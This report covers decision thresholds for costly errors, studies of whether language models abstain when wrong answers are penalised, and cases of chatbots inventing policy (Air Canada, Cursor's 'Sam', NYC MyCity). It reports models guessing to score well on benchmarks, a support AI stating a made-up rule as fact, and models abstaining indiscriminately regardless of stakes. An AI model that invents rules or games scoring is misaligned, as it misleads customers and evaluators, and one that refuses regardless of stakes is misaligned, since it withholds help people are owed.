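net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here TP is the number of correct alerts, FP the number of false alarms, n the number of patients and p the decision threshold. The last term, p/(1 − p), converts false alarms into an equivalent number of correct alerts. At a threshold of 1/21 it equals 1/20, so 20 false alarms cancel out one correct alert. Vickers and colleagues compare this conversion to that of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars, and has to convert one currency to the other before calculating the profit.

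In the earlier hospital example, 50 of 1,000 patients were infected. The table compares using the software with alerting on everyone and alerting on no one, under three views of how bad a miss is. Net benefit is per 1,000 patients.

| | Correct alerts | False alarms | Miss costs 2 false alarms | Miss costs 20 | Miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 40 | 95 | −7.5 | 35.3 | 39.1 |
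| Alert on everyone | 50 | 950 | −425 | 2.5 | 40.5 |
| Alert on no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If missing an infection is as bad as 20 false alarms, the software is as useful as a system that finds about 35 infections with no false alarms. If a miss is only as bad as 2 false alarms, the hospital is better off with no alerts, and if a miss is as bad as 100, the hospital is better off having nurses examine everyone. The software beats both alternatives whenever a miss is as bad as about 2.4 to 85 false alarms, which corresponds to thresholds from 30% down to 1.2%. These are also the infection rates among patients with and without an alert, because the software helps only if the infection rate is above the threshold among the patients it flags and below it among the rest.

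The hospital can also use net benefit to work out how accurate the software must be. If one miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, and the software still raises 95 false alarms, it would need to catch only 8 of the 50 infections, a sensitivity of 16%, to beat both alerting on everyone and alerting on no one. The requirement is very low because both alternatives are so poor. Now suppose that nurses without software would find 30 infections and raise 40 false alarms, a net benefit of 28. To replace their judgement, the software would have to catch at least 33 infections, a sensitivity of 66%.

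### Objections to putting a price on errors

Calculating the threshold requires a ratio of costs that is often unknown. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* argues that in most applications the gain from a correct alert and the loss from a false one are impossible to measure. In one version of the student example, Yamin and colleagues replace the cost of unnecessary support with a note that the support takes about 45 minutes. The right response is then to give the probability of dropping out, point out that the cost is missing, and make no decision.

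However, a rough range for how bad one error is relative to the other is often enough. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, tested a model on 740 men whose doctors had recommended a prostate biopsy, 192 of whom had cancer. Using the model was better than biopsying every man at thresholds of about 10% or more, and better than biopsying none at thresholds up to about 90%. The paper suggests that men's own thresholds might run from 10% to 40%, since a man with a threshold of 50% would consider an unnecessary biopsy as bad as a missed cancer. The model was better than both alternatives across this likely range, so people didn't have to agree on a single threshold to decide whether to use it.

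Doctors can help set the range by saying how many biopsies they would do to find one cancer. An answer of ten implies a threshold of 10%, at which a missed cancer is, in the doctor's judgment, nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. But doctors' habits can reflect fear of lawsuits as well as concern for patients. Researchers need to choose the range before they see the results. The 2019 guide by Vickers and colleagues warns against finding the thresholds at which a model does well and then recommending them to patients. If the best option changes within the reasonable range, the guide would usually call the model's benefit unproven or limit the model's use to people with particular preferences.

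Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention a deeper objection, that some harms have no common scale, so no ratio is correct even in principle. One reply is to set a hard limit instead of a ratio. Franc and colleagues study a system that answers as many cases as it can while keeping the average cost of errors on those cases below a fixed level. They prove that the best strategy is again to answer when the expected cost of an error is below a threshold, though the threshold now comes from the limit.

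A hospital could similarly require software to miss no more than 1 infection in 20, and then choose the version with the fewest false alarms. The hospital would still be trading misses against false alarms, but refusing one trade, such as 300 more false alarms for one more infection found, doesn't seem to commit it to trading them at the same rate in every case. The hospital still has to decide where to set the limit.

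The person who sets the threshold may also leave out costs that fall on other people. Suppose undetected fraud costs a benefits office £2,000 on average, and investigating an honest family costs it £200 in staff time. The office would investigate whenever the chance of fraud was above 9%. If the investigation also costs the family £1,800 in stopped payments and late fees, a false alarm costs £2,000 in total and the threshold rises to 50%. Even when the threshold counts everyone's costs, most of the errors may still fall on the same few families. The office could limit the error rate for each group or compensate families it wrongly investigates. Paying compensation would also give the office a reason to use the higher threshold.

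Both rules assume that the probabilities are right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. Vickers and colleagues illustrate the danger by dividing all of a cancer model's predictions by ten. The model would still rank patients in the same order, but a man with a 40% risk would hear that it was 4% and probably refuse a biopsy.

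Small errors matter less, because a probability only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. If the threshold is 80%, the decision is the same whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. If a model ranks cases well but gives poor probabilities, Elkan suggests finding the best cut-off by experiment. An organisation can do this with past cases that have known outcomes.

A cut-off chosen this way can fail when the base rate changes. If the infection software moved to a ward where only 1 patient in 200 is infected, and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, fewer than 4% of its alerts would be right. That is below the 4.8% threshold, so the ward would be better off without the alerts. Elkan gives a formula for adjusting the probabilities to a new base rate, but it assumes that infected patients look the same on both wards, and that uninfected patients do too.

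The calculation works even if errors are not independent, because the average number of errors is the same whether they come one at a time or all together. But it does assume that each error does the same harm however many others happen with it. Thirty false alarms spread over a month waste a few minutes each, but thirty in one hour could keep every nurse away from a patient whose heart has stopped. The hospital can deal with this by treating a burst of alarms as a separate, more harmful event, or by limiting the number of alerts per hour and showing the most urgent first.

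Rare catastrophes are the hardest case. Suppose a missed warning at a chemical plant could cause an explosion a million times as costly as a needless shutdown. The threshold for a shutdown would be about one in a million, and engineers would need many millions of cases to check whether the software's probabilities were accurate when they were that small. Using a range of costs doesn't help much, because if the explosion might be anywhere from 100,000 to 100 million times as costly, the threshold varies by a factor of 1,000.

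People also disagree about whether to minimise the average. The 2019 guide defends averages by arguing that someone choosing between two bus routes that take 30 and 35 minutes on average should take the faster one, even if the difference is not statistically significant. This is reasonable for bus journeys, where a bad choice wastes a few minutes. But Vickers and colleagues accepted in 2008 that doctors replacing an established practice may want to be sure that a new model has only a low chance of making patients worse off. There is a stronger reason for the same caution at a plant that could explode, because many years of cheaper running can't make up for one explosion.

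In such cases a fixed safeguard is usually better than a precisely calculated threshold. The plant can install a valve that opens at a set pressure regardless of the software's output, and use the software only for decisions below that pressure. Engineers still have to choose the pressure, and a valve that opens too readily can also be dangerous if it releases something toxic.

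## Whether language models hold back when a wrong answer is costly

If a wrong answer loses three points, a right one gains one, and abstaining scores zero, a language model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. To test whether models do this, researchers have stated the penalty in the prompt and counted how often the models abstain. Frontier models have abstained more as the penalty grew, though not enough, while small models have hardly responded to its size.

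### Why models guess

In their April 2026 *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues trace the guessing to two stages of a model's development. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a model can learn them from enough text, but birthdays don't, so it can't work out a date that its training text never mentioned. For an earlier preprint, *Why language models hallucinate*, the same group asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

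"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares writing with an easier task, sorting statements into true and false. A model that wrote only true statements could also sort statements, by accepting the ones it gave a high probability. A model that sorts badly must therefore also write falsehoods, and the paper proves that its error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting. When facts follow no pattern, a model fails to sort statements about the ones its training text left out.

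The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text helps to estimate how many are missing from it. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model just after pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This applies to a model that closely imitates its training text, and ordinary text rarely contains "I don't know". OpenAI's plain-language summary, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

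Later training could teach a language model to hold back, but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Suppose two models each know 600 of 1,000 answers. One abstains on the rest, while the other guesses and gets 40 more right. The model that guesses scores 64% against the other's 60%, even though it has made 360 false statements. Developers who want to top the rankings therefore have a reason to let their models keep guessing.

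### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", a prompt that includes the marking scheme. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns t, the confidence threshold for answering. At a threshold of 0.75, the model is instructed to abstain if its answer is less than 75% likely to be right, and told that an abstention counts as 75% correct. This creates the same incentive as deducting 3 points for a wrong answer and giving 0 for an abstention.

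One experiment tested four frontier models of the time on 4,326 short, difficult factual questions from the SimpleQA test, at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below a program that abstains on every question.

At a threshold of 0.75, a score that low means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right. The frontier models responded to the stakes but still gave many answers that were not worth giving. They may have overestimated their chances of being right, or not compared those chances with the threshold.

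Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, examines these explanations separately in much smaller models. The main experiment covers 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training). They come from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Moon asked each checkpoint 500 trivia questions with the open rubric, then again with this line added: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average share of questions on which the checkpoints abstained.

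| | No scoring rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the penalty for a wrong answer nine times as large, so abstention should rise. Instead, it fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

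### Why frequent abstention is not caution

With the extra line, the models abstained just as often when the penalty for errors was small as when it was large. An evaluator who tried only the 0.75 threshold would see 91% abstention and might conclude that the large penalty had made the models careful. A chatbot that behaved this way would decline nine out of ten questions, whether they were about a shop's opening hours or drug doses. To show that a model responds to stakes, an evaluator has to ask the same questions with different penalties and see whether the model's decisions change.

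Some tests can't show whether a model holds back when a wrong answer would be harmful, because holding back is always correct on them. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, 57 models classified microbes with invented names and could reply "NA" if they did not know the species. The share of made-up answers ranged from 0.5% to 92% across the models. These results are useful to a microbiologist choosing a model, but a program that always replied "NA" would have got full marks.

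Some of the flat abstention in Moon's table could be reasonable, because a model that rated every answer as less than 50% likely to be right would correctly abstain at all three thresholds. With the extra line and a threshold of 0.5, the final version of one model, OLMo 3, declined 483 of 500 questions, and when it had to answer those questions, it was right only 32% of the time. Still, the checkpoints could have answered far more questions if they had better estimated which of their answers were right. A ceiling on abstention also doesn't explain all of the flatness, because four other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the extra line, and the higher threshold raised that by at most 3.4 points.

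Individual decisions were also inconsistent. If a model's estimate of its chance of being right stays the same, it should never decline a question at one threshold and then answer it at a stricter one. Without the extra line, the checkpoints broke this or a similar consistency rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and one checkpoint did so on 40%. Wording had more effect than the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, two paraphrases of the same instruction produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%, while a prompt that allowed abstention without giving a threshold produced 55%.

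Moon then gave each model its own earlier answer, the probability that the answer was correct and the scoring rule, so the model didn't have to estimate anything. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct is worth giving at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. Poor self-knowledge therefore can't fully explain the problem, although some models seemed to use their own estimates of whether the answer was correct as well as the stated probability.

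Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better on this exercise, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they judged their own answers, the higher threshold raised their abstention rate by only about 3 points.

Small models have similar trouble weighing misses against false alarms. Yamin and colleagues gave six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters the facts of a case and the penalty for each kind of error, then asked for a probability and a decision. The cases came from 20 datasets in fields such as medicine, finance and equipment failure. When the models replied without working through the problem, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same reply. For instance, a model might put the risk at 30% but choose not to act, even though the penalties made acting the better choice at any risk above 9%.

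When the prompt mentioned the consequences of errors, the models' probability estimates also shifted by 16 to 24 percentage points after allowing for random variation, although the evidence was the same. A model that raises its estimate of a risk when a miss would be serious, and then also applies a lower threshold, counts the seriousness of the miss twice. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the contradictions to between 5% and 8% for three of the six models, but the other three still contradicted themselves far more often.

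### Larger models

These results may not carry over to frontier models. Moon's largest models had 32 billion parameters, and in three model families the larger version responded more to a stated probability. At a threshold of 0.75, one of the 32-billion-parameter models also scored higher than it would have by always abstaining, which none of the 12 small checkpoints did. Kalai and colleagues' frontier models abstained more at higher thresholds, whereas Moon found no detectable increase in abstention between 0.75 and 0.9 in four small models on a similar set of questions. Yamin and colleagues earlier tested whether frontier models' decisions match their stated beliefs, and describe the models as imperfect but fairly coherent.

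Larger models do seem to have a usable measure of their own uncertainty. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. Its confidence in the first round, calculated from the probabilities it gave each option, was by far the best predictor of whether it would abstain in the second. In another model, Gemma 3 27B, the researchers altered the internal signals associated with confidence. It abstained 66.5% of the time when they suppressed confidence as far as they could, and 7% when they boosted it.

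A model that has the signal may not use it well. GPT-4o got 637 questions right when it had to answer. When it was allowed to abstain and warned that it was "better to be safe than sorry", it answered 434 and got 300 right. It gave up about 337 right answers to avoid about 229 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good.

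GPT-4o also abstained on 47% of questions when the prompt told it to abstain only if its confidence was below 10%, according to Moon's summary of the same research. Each question had four options, so the best one was always at least 25% likely to be right, and a model following the instruction would have answered every question. Gemma abstained too rarely. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find a prompt that worked well.

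Other experiments that Moon reviews had equally mixed results. In one, frontier models declined more questions as the penalty grew, but not as many as they should have. In another, the abstention rate barely changed. None of this work covers the strongest models of late 2026, so how well those models respond to a stated penalty is still unknown.

### What a 59% "hallucination rate" means

The best-known public figures on abstention in current models come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI systems. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its test, which originally had 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The models can't search the web, and the prompt tells them that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. The test's hallucination rate is

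wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right.

Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). In late October, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The firm's leaderboard, *All evaluations*, lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% at medium effort, so a buyer needs to know the setting as well as the model. These rates are not directly comparable with those in the 2025 paper because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the questions in October and removed those that had become too easy.

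GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate of 59% is different from the share of its answers that are wrong. Two older models from the 2025 paper show how far apart the two figures can be. GPT-5, at high effort, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. Per 1,000 questions, these rates work out as follows.

| | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
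|---|---|---|
| Right | 390 | 160 |
| Wrong | 494 | 218 |
| Abstained or partly right | 116 | 622 |
| Hallucination rate | 81% | 26% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 49% | 22% |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 56% | 58% |

Haiku's hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's, but the answers it gave were slightly more likely to be false because, although it abstained far more often, it also got far fewer questions right. Accuracy has risen a great deal since then, and Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the revised questions right. A model with that accuracy and a hallucination rate of 59% would give about 124 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, or about 14% of the answers it gave.

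A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either. The very small model LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, 8%, and a program that always abstained would score 0%. The firm therefore also publishes a net score that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so guessing is worthwhile when a model is more than 50% likely to be right. A program that always abstained would score zero on this measure, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 paper. Because the penalty is fixed, neither figure shows whether a model would abstain more if errors were penalized more heavily.

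Other organisations use "hallucination rate" for different measures. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, which preceded GPT-6.2 Astra, first listed a rate of 4.2%, then 2% within hours. OpenAI said its fixes were meant to give the best estimate of the model's performance. Neither figure is comparable with Artificial Analysis's 59%.

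### A threshold outside the model

Developers can also use software, rather than the model, to decide when to withhold an answer. The model answers every question, and the developer uses a second prompt to ask it whether the answer is correct. The software reads the probability the model assigns to "yes" and shows the answer only if that probability is above the threshold. The raw probabilities are usually too high, so the developer first corrects them using questions with known answers.

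With an external threshold, raising the threshold can never increase the number of answers. In Moon's experiment, the 12 checkpoints with an external threshold answered 46% of questions at 0.5, and 71% of those answers were right. They answered 17% at 0.75, with 82% right, and 4% at 0.9, with 89% right. With the "I abstain" line, the same checkpoints answered 7% to 9% of questions at every threshold. The external threshold scored clearly better at 0.5. At 0.75 the difference was too small to be sure of, and at 0.9 neither method did much better or worse than abstaining on everything.

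The correction can fail when the questions change. When Moon calibrated the probabilities on one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, and used them on another, PopQA, the system answered 29% of questions at a threshold of 0.75 and scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. When calibrated on PopQA and used on TriviaQA, it was too cautious. A company that calibrates its chatbot on common questions could therefore get too many wrong answers when customers ask obscure ones. The correction also needs enough marked examples. For one model, at a threshold of 0.75, it beat always abstaining with 200 examples but not with 100.

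A better checker helps a model decide when to hold back. Terven and colleagues compared several methods on Qwen3-14B, averaging over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. When the prompt only stated the threshold, the model answered 79% of TriviaQA questions and got 43% of those wrong. When the threshold was instead applied outside the model, to the model's corrected probabilities, it answered 20% and got 23% of those wrong. The researchers then trained a separate copy of the model to judge answers, using 8,000 marked examples. With this "selector", the system answered 31% and got 14.5% of those wrong.

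On a different set of questions, NQ-Open, the selector let through fewer than 10% of answers, and 43% of those were wrong, which is worse than always abstaining. Marking errors were part of the reason, because the software counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched a listed answer. ChatGPT proposed new labels for 150 responses from the two sets of questions. One person reviewed them all and judged that 40 of the responses the software had marked wrong were right. After the researchers corrected those cases, the selector's score on NQ-Open was too close to zero to tell whether it was better or worse than always abstaining.

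### Consistency checks

Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. The three birthdays it gave for Kalai differ, so a program could withhold all of them without access to the real date. Terven and colleagues describe two versions of this method. SelfCheckGPT looks for contradictions between several passages on the same subject, and "semantic entropy" groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups.

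Checking whether a model gives the same answer when asked a question repeatedly requires no outside database, which helps when nobody has a list of right answers. The main weakness is that a model can repeat the same mistake. If its training text is full of a popular misconception, it may give the same false answer ten times, and the check will treat that answer as reliable. Asking repeatedly also takes several times as much computing as asking once. The level of agreement is not the probability that an answer is correct, so a developer who wants a 90% threshold still needs marked examples to find out how much agreement is enough.

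### Training models to abstain

Training the model to hold back would be the most direct remedy, but results have been uneven. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, when it should have answered more at the lower threshold. Training on four thresholds instead of two corrected this. But in both versions, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made the model answer at least 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.75, up from almost none. A customer who asks for a short answer could therefore make the model less cautious by accident.

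Terven and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several responses to a question and training favours those that score best. None of the changes they tested gave a consistent improvement. One difficulty they point to is that if every sampled response is an answer rather than an abstention, a stricter threshold lowers all the scores by the same amount. The differences between the scores stay the same, so the model learns nothing about the threshold.

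Supervised training, which shows a model examples of the right decision, worked better for Yamin and colleagues. After training on worked calculations, three of their six models contradicted their own probabilities in fewer than 2% of decisions when the costs appeared in a familiar form. Unfamiliar descriptions of the costs, such as a bet instead of an insurance premium, caused more errors. When a whole class of descriptions was new, the versions trained to give only a probability and a decision still made inconsistent decisions 16% to 43% of the time.

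The study also trained models to detect when a prompt left out a cost. Before training, models replying directly correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in 11% to 43% of cases. After training, five of the six did so in at least 93%. A single model made worse decisions when it also had to check for missing costs, so for five of the six, the most reliable system used one model to check and another to decide.

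*Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) analyses an idealised learner that sees correctly labelled yes-or-no examples and should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds a set threshold. Up to a threshold of 0.5, being allowed to abstain does not help, because a coin flip is already right half the time. Above 0.5, abstaining can reduce the expected loss by a factor of at most 2 at a threshold of 0.75 and at most 5 at 0.9. The actual reduction depends on what the learner has to learn.

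Suppose a learner must find the age at which a discount begins, and it has seen that people aged 58 pay full price and people aged 63 don't. It needs to abstain only for ages 59 to 62. If the discount covers an unknown band of ages, and everyone seen so far has paid full price, the band could lie in any gap between their ages. The learner would have to abstain for almost every age to rule out errors, so abstaining helps much less. These are worst-case proofs about simple rules, and it isn't clear which kind of problem a language model's factual knowledge resembles.

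For a developer with a few hundred marked questions from real users, an external threshold is probably the safest choice for now, as long as someone marks new questions when the subject or the customers change. Training may suit a product with a single fixed level of risk. Moon cites earlier work in which models each trained for one penalty did better than an external threshold when penalties were high. A pharmacy's chatbot could use such a model for drug interactions and an ordinary one for opening hours, but it would first have to sort the questions correctly.

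## Invented policy text

Guessing does more damage when a chatbot answers for the organisation that makes the rules, because customers take the guess as a rule. The chatbot may invent a rule, misread a real one, or give one that has expired or is meant for somebody else. Customers can't tell these four errors apart, so it makes sense to treat them together.

Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days after purchase, or 60 days for members of its loyalty scheme. Until last March, everyone had 90 days.

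| Error | What the chatbot tells a customer | Usual cause | Does retrieval fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule that never existed | Gifts can come back at any time | No document covers gifts, or the customer has demanded an explanation | Only if the system declines when it finds nothing relevant |
| A real rule misread | The 30 days start on delivery | The search finds a passage about exchanges, or the model misreads the right one | Often, though the model can still misread |
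| An outdated rule | Everyone has 90 days | The old page and the new one conflict | Only if someone removes or dates the old page |
| A rule applied to the wrong person | A non-member has 60 days | The chatbot doesn't know who is asking | No, because the missing fact is about the customer |

Retrieval works best when the documents contain the answer and the model would otherwise rely on its training. When the documents don't contain the answer, the search may still return the nearest passages, and the model may invent a rule from them. Alaska's courts had this problem with a chatbot for probate, the legal process of passing on a dead person's property. Its developers meant it to use only the courts' own documents. But when testers asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, though the state has no law school, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court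 system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026).

Retrieval can spread an outdated rule if the old page is still online and the search ranks it first. An answer that closely follows a current page can also mislead. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* describes answers that state a general rule correctly but omit an exception or a personal circumstance that changes its meaning. A chatbot can avoid some of these errors by first asking a question, such as whether the customer is a member.

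### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case is described in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. Moffatt read in an answer from the site's chatbot that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduction "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The answer linked to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled out claims made after the trip.

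Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 (all amounts are in Canadian dollars) and, five days later, a ticket home for $845.38. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned whether Moffatt could claim this fare afterwards. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November and later sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. In February an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link, and the two sides could not agree on a refund.

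Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The well-known phrase "separate legal entity" comes from Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, not from the airline. He used it to describe what the argument implied, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

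The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the other page. Rivers rejected this because Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no reason to know which part was accurate. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and Moffatt had lost money by reasonably relying on it.

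The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees. The damages seem to be $20 too low. The tribunal put the total for the two tickets at $1,630.36 instead of $1,640.36, and the reduced fare to Toronto, with charges and tax, at $474.23 instead of $464.23.

The record doesn't establish that the Air Canada chatbot's answer was a language model's hallucination, although commentary such as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) often presents it as one. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Sookman, a Canadian lawyer who writes on internet law, cites a report that the airline did not build it with AI. An employee may have typed the wrong rule into a script or failed to remove an old one.

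Rivers held that a chatbot and an ordinary web page should be treated alike, but did not decide how accurate a chatbot must be for its owner to have taken reasonable care. Sookman suggests that Air Canada might have defended itself by explaining how it had trained and tested the chatbot, and arguing that the answer was wrong but not negligent.

### Cursor's login policy

In April 2025 a bug began logging out users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant, when they switched between devices. Customers who asked why got an email from "Sam" in customer support, who called this "expected behavior" under a new policy of one device per subscription. There was no such policy, and Sam was an AI system. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, describes reports that users cancelled their subscriptions as the news spread, but does not say how many. Michael Truell, one of the company's founders,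 apologised on Reddit and said the company was investigating the bug. The company then began labelling AI replies to support emails.

The customers' question probably made an invented rule more likely. Asking why something happened assumes there is a reason, and a policy is a plausible one if the system has no record of a bug. The answer also did more harm than "I don't know" would have. A programmer who works on both a laptop and a desktop may wait a week for the bug to be fixed, but has good reason to cancel if the company has banned the second device.

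Labelling the email would have given customers a reason to doubt it, but they still wouldn't have known whether the policy was real. A check that blocked any rule without a matching document could have stopped the email.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners check the city's rules. Journalists who tested it the following year found that it gave illegal advice, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). It told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and told shops they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. It also suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. These examples don't give an error rate, but they show that wrong advice could harm people who never used the chatbot, such as a waiter whose employer followed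 it and took some of their tips.

City officials knew about the Air Canada case. Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small businesses, told a panel "That can't happen to government", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024). After the journalists' first report, the city improved some answers, seemed to narrow the questions the chatbot would take, and told users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. Business owners therefore could not rely on the chatbot to check the rules, although that was its purpose.

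In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at about half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down, with a notice that its "beta test has ended". City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) confirmed in July that it was gone, although city agencies still use other AI tools.

### How accurate a policy chatbot needs to be

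Stacey Marz, who runs the administration of Alaska's courts, told NBC News that the probate chatbot needed to be "100% accurate", because people who acted on a wrong or incomplete answer could suffer serious harm. No language model can be guaranteed to meet that standard, and the courts' own staff probably wouldn't meet it either. A more useful standard depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and how likely the user is to act on it before discovering the mistake.

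Suppose a right answer about refunds saves $6 of people's time, while a wrong one costs a customer $650, roughly what Moffatt lost. If the chatbot abstains, the question goes to an employee, which we value at $0. The chatbot should then answer only when it is more than 99.1% likely to be right. If only one customer in ten would act on the wrong answer, the average cost falls to $65 and the threshold to about 92%. For a question about closing time, where a right answer saves $6 and a wrong one costs $6, the threshold is 50%, so a single accuracy target would not suit both kinds of question.

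The one-in-ten assumption is probably too generous for an official chatbot. People ask the organisation because they don't know the rule, and they have no obvious reason to check the answer elsewhere. They may discover the error only when the organisation refuses their claim, after they have bought the ticket.

The number of questions matters too. The Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot received more than 657,000 questions from 23 February to 30 April 2026, according to the agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026). That is about 9,800 a day. If 99% of the answers were right, about 98 a day would be wrong, and at 90%, about 980 would be.

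The number of right answers also grows with volume, but one misread rule can mislead everyone who asks the same question. If people can ask general questions without logging in, the agency can't easily contact them afterwards.

### Measured accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Canada's figures are unusually detailed because its auditors tested both the tax agency's staff and its chatbot, Charlie. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) covers 167 calls that auditors made between February and May 2025 and a sample of recorded calls from the public. The agency replaced Charlie with a generative version in November 2025. Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025) gives the new version's result in the agency's own tests. The last row of the table, for the British government's GOV.UK Chat, comes from *5 things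 we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

| Who answered | Test | Accurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian tax staff | Auditors' calls, general questions on individual tax | 17% |
| Canadian tax staff | Recorded calls, general questions on individual tax | 50% |
| Canadian tax staff | Recorded calls, questions about a caller's own tax account | 93% |
| Old Charlie | Auditors' six tax questions | 2 of 6 |
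| Other public AI tools | The same six questions | 5 of 6 |
| New Charlie | Agency's tests before release | About 90% |
| GOV.UK Chat | Government's own assessment, all topics | 90% |

The table does not show that the new Charlie is five times as accurate as a human, because the auditors and the agency asked different questions and the agency was assessing its own product. The agency's record of assessing its own staff is a reason for caution. In a sample of business-tax calls, its evaluators rated every call accurate and complete, but the auditors found that 90% were accurate and only 50% were complete. One evaluator passed a call after assessing a single answer, although its other answers were wrong. According to CFJC Today, the agency has since changed its training and reports that its staff now exceed 90%.

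No one knows how accurate the new Charlie is in use, either. The agency says it would have to review all the transcripts to find out exactly how many questions the chatbot has answered correctly. A random sample of a few hundred would give a good estimate with much less work.

GOV.UK Chat's 90% is up from 76% in its earliest benchmark. Assessors pass an answer only if it meets all the standards of published government content, and many of the failed answers got part of the question right. This strictness makes the 90% more impressive, but a partly correct answer may leave out the exception that applies to the person asking. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists completeness separately from factual accuracy, along with other criteria such as staying within the retrieved text and giving consistent answers.

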